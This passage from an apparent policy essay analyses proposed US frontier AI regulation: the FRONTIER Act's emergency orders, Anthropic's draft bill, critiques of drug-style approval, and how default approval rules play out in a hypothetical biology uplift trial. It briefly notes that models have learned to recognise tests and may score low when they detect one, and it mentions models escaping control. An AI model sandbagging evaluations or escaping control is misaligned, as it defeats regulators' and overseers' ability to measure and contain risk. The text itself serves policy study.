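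Writing the requirements during training would save months, but as Salvador acknowledges, nobody yet knows how to write a complete list for AI. The FAA's good safety record supports the general method, but the agency also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after Boeing employees had misled it about a new flight-control system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

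Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, but no official has to approve the report or the model. To stop a model, the Secretary must find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon in a way that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

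The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act against a model that poses a risk now even if the disaster would come later, such as a model that might help someone build a weapon next year. But a court might expect something closer to an emergency. The bill also doesn't say how probable a "material" risk has to be.

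The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also judges the case, or can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing.

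A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing on the first day, the order lapses a week after the Secretary's decision, so it can last at most about 37 days. If the developer waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary never decides, there can be no final order, and the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

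A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. A federal court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one follows.

These rules would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it lost Fable on the basis of verbal evidence. The government would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and share its evidence. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the government would also have struggled to show a risk of 50 deaths. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. But they could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services.

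The bill also has a lower threshold, which does not block anything. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, the organisation reports on whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. If they are not, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. Later regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but under the bill a model can fail this test and stay on the market as long as the risk isn't imminent.

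If the verifier finds an imminent risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to reply. Blocking the model would take a written finding, notices to Congress and perhaps a hearing and a lawsuit, while leaving it alone takes no work. Export licensing officers face the same imbalance, since refusing a license takes more work than approving one.

### Anthropic's alternative

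Anthropic's draft covers harms of about the same size, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft therefore includes the lost benefit from the break-even rule but omits the expected loss. This wording favours release, although a judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, since the department has to prove it.

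Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because an independent court can review an order more fairly than the Secretary who issued it. The disadvantage is delay, since the model stays available under Anthropic's draft until a judge agrees, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect when the developer receives it. A law could combine the two by having a short provisional order take effect at once and a court then examine the evidence afresh.

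The proposals also differ in how far they trust evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction. This punishes leniency, but it may also encourage verifiers to report every possible fault. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

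Both proposals would override state laws on AI transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so tightening those standards would take another act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

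### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

None of the bills goes as far as drug regulation, and there are serious arguments for stopping short of it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto based on the results, and argues that this method depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

Unlike a drug, which is a molecule that stays the same, an AI model keeps changing as developers and customers train it further or build software around it. The regulator therefore has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

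Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades, and trials with thousands of patients show how often it happens. AI testers have no agreed list of possible disasters, let alone a probability for each, and mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

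Regulators would also have trouble seeing what AI companies do. The FDA knows which drugs are in trials, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce oversees AI. A developer could use an unapproved model internally, thieves could steal it, or a company abroad could offer a similar one.

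Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk. Enforcement may have become a little easier since 2024, because training a frontier model now costs so much that officials can identify most of the companies doing it. Measuring catastrophic risk has probably become harder, because models have learned to recognise tests.

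They leave open the possibility that approval could work. They value tying testing to a veto because companies test more carefully when the regulator can refuse them. Companies also behave better when they expect to return with another product. This incentive should be strong for AI developers, who release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell advise learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, while researchers improve the tests. American drug regulation developed similarly. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from sale, but federal review before sale began only in the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under this plan, the worst harm might happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it. Gradual learning works well for dangers that first appear as small accidents, but it is a poor defence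 against a model that can help start a pandemic.

### Too broad, too costly or too political

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise more practical objections in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Tests before sale work best when they resemble real use, as crash tests do, but a general-purpose model has no particular task for a test to resemble. One reply is that the reviewer doesn't have to test every use. A gate meant to prevent catastrophes can focus on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, though it will then miss dangers that aren't on the list.

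Updates are harder to deal with. If every change needed approval, developers would put off fixing faults, but if none did, they could get a harmless version approved and then alter it. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe future changes in their first application, so that one approval covers both the device and those changes. An AI regulator could do the same for changes within stated limits, but a developer can't always predict which small change will have a large effect.

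Guha and colleagues also warn that a threshold based on computing power will become outdated, because small models keep catching up with large ones. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold as large models become harmless, but doesn't let them lower it when small ones become dangerous.

Critics also argue that licensing protects large companies, since small ones can't afford the paperwork, and that industries are good at capturing licensing bodies. The bill partly answers this by reserving its heavier duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Its emergency orders cover every developer above the computing threshold, so a small company with a very dangerous model could still be subject to one. A regime that required approval would favour large companies more, because they could more easily pay for the tests and withstand the delay.

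Their last objection is that AI may be the wrong target. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials and a laboratory, and regulating those might do more good. This is a strong argument for screening orders of synthetic DNA, whatever happens to AI law, but a weaker one against a deployment gate, because laboratory rules do nothing about hacking or a model that escapes control.

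The libertarian Cato Institute is more concerned about political abuse. It expects any agency with a veto over AI to punish companies the government dislikes, which is especially dangerous when the product can write political speech. Yet it considers the secret arrangement of 2026 even worse than formal approval, because the arrangement has no public standard, published reasoning or proper appeal. It asks Congress to replace the arrangement with clear limits on the government's power.

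Its criticism of the present system is persuasive, but its claim that formal processes guarantee fair treatment is too strong. Export licensing is governed by a statute, and exporters still wait months without a decision or reasons. A law on AI would itself have to provide the missing protections.

### Where to place the default and the limit

A compromise is for regulators to refuse a new model by default only if it exceeds a measured capability, such as a given amount of help to an amateur attempting a dangerous task. They would use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to set the default. If they refused every new model until someone approved it, reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless ones. But if they never refused by default, developers would have little reason to investigate awkward results.

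Developers benefit from a low score, and a model that detects that it is being tested may produce one. An inconclusive result should therefore count as above the limit, which is how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This would delay some harmless models.

The limit also needs a fixed reference point, or each release will excuse the next. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule here. It ignores the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source isn't another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's output by pointing to a rival's. (The bill also covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's model makes the assistance public.)

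The bill's comparison of benefits and risks is less fixed, because under the break-even rule a new model that is twice as useful could be almost twice as likely to cause the same disaster and still pass. Congress could add a maximum risk that no benefit can override. This limit would sometimes block a model that would do more good than harm on average, and it would need revising as tests improve. To keep the revisions from becoming another kind of drift, officials could make them on a fixed timetable, publish their reasons, and never revise the limit during a review it would affect.

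### Getting evidence and an answer

Reviewers who see only the developer's results need some of their own. Suppose a developer submits 100 experiments, of which five are misleading, and the regulator repeats 20 at random. The regulator has a 68% chance of repeating at least one of the five. If the developer knows which 20 the regulator will choose, it can make sure those are sound, and the chance falls to zero. Salvador therefore suggests keeping the list secret. He also suggests that the regulator build up a set of private tests, because repeating the developer's experiments can't show what it left out.

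This would require expensive staff and computing power. The regulator would also need full access to the model, which would add another place it could be stolen from. If developers paid for the work, they should owe the same fee whether they pass or fail.

Silence should never count as approval, but the regulator must also be required to decide, or difficult cases will sit in a queue, as new chemicals did after 2016. A law might give the regulator 60 days to decide. If it missed that deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision within two weeks, but the court would not make the decision itself.

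Because strict deadlines can tempt reviewers to approve, they should be able to answer "not yet" if they list the missing evidence. A cautious regulator could abuse this by asking for one more test every time, so the law might allow only two such answers before a final decision.

### Partial and temporary approval

In a staged release, the developer might begin with a few customers, or offer the model to everyone with its riskiest abilities blocked. Early users can reveal accidents and faulty safeguards while the developer can still switch the model off, so publishing the weights has to come last. Early use reveals much less about deliberate misuse, because few malicious users are likely to be approved. Early customers also gain an advantage over their competitors, so the regulator should publish how it chooses them.

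An approval with conditions should lapse if the developer doesn't meet them in time. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies. Automatic expiry would have given them a much stronger reason to finish.

Who has to make the case again depends on whether the restriction or the approval expires. Under the FRONTIER Act the restriction expires, so the government has to justify it again every 90 days. If the approval expired instead, the developer would have to justify continued sales. An expiring approval protects the public better when evidence is scarce, but millions of people may depend on a model by the time its approval runs out, and the regulator may not dare to let it lapse. Removing only the risky feature might be a more credible penalty. Salvador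 sees no need for regular renewal, given how fast the technology moves. This is sensible for approvals in general, but an unfinished safety study still needs a deadline.

### Records and appeals

Approval rates don't show how many applications developers withdrew or modified, so the regulator should publish those numbers alongside approvals and refusals. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order. But if a developer quietly changed its model and the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the public might not find out, though Congress would. With only a handful of large developers, even totals could identify a company. Publishing them after a six-month delay would reduce the commercial harm and still let outsiders look for drift.

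A developer can usually appeal a refusal, but people whom an approved model might harm generally can't challenge the approval, so a reviewer who wants to stay out of court has a reason to approve. At a minimum, the Secretary should have to answer a verifier's warning in writing within a few days. Congress could also let an independent official ask a court to review a decision not to act. This would cause more lawsuits and delay, and if anyone could bring a case, rival companies would use lawsuits against each other.

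### One model under both defaults

Suppose a developer tests a new model by giving 200 people with no training in biology a harmless planning task that resembles part of making a dangerous pathogen. Of the 100 who use the model, 38 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 who use only a search engine. Under a limit set in advance, the model can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The measured increase is 8 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 5 points to an increase of 21, so the test has not shown whether the model is within the limit.

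If release is the default, the developer can publish this result and put the model on sale. The Secretary could issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, perhaps covering only biological questions, since the bill allows partial restrictions. But the order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if a larger trial took ten weeks, the Secretary would have to justify a final order with the existing trial, which might have found no effect at all. The developer would have little reason to pay for a better trial, because the result could only threaten a product it was already selling.

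If refusal is the default above the limit, the inconclusive result counts against the developer, so the regulator answers "not yet" and allows a first release with biological questions blocked. The developer pays for a second trial with 400 people in each group, and the regulator combines the results of both trials so that the developer can't discard the worse one. The table shows two possible results.

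| Both trials combined | Release by default | Refusal by default |
|---|---|---|
| Increase of 4 points (95% interval from −2 to just under 10) | The full model has been on sale for ten weeks, without evident harm | The regulator approves the full model after ten weeks |
| Increase of 13 points (95% interval from 7 to 19) | The full model stays on sale, because the government still can't prove that it exceeds the limit | Biological questions stay blocked, because the developer can't prove that it is within the limit |

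With the first result, refusing by default has denied biologists ten weeks of useful help. With the second, the evidence is still inconclusive after a thousand people have taken part, so the default decides the outcome again. The model probably exceeds the limit, and under the release default the public has been using it all along. A third trial could give the Secretary grounds for a new order if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but the order would come too late if the developer has published the weights.
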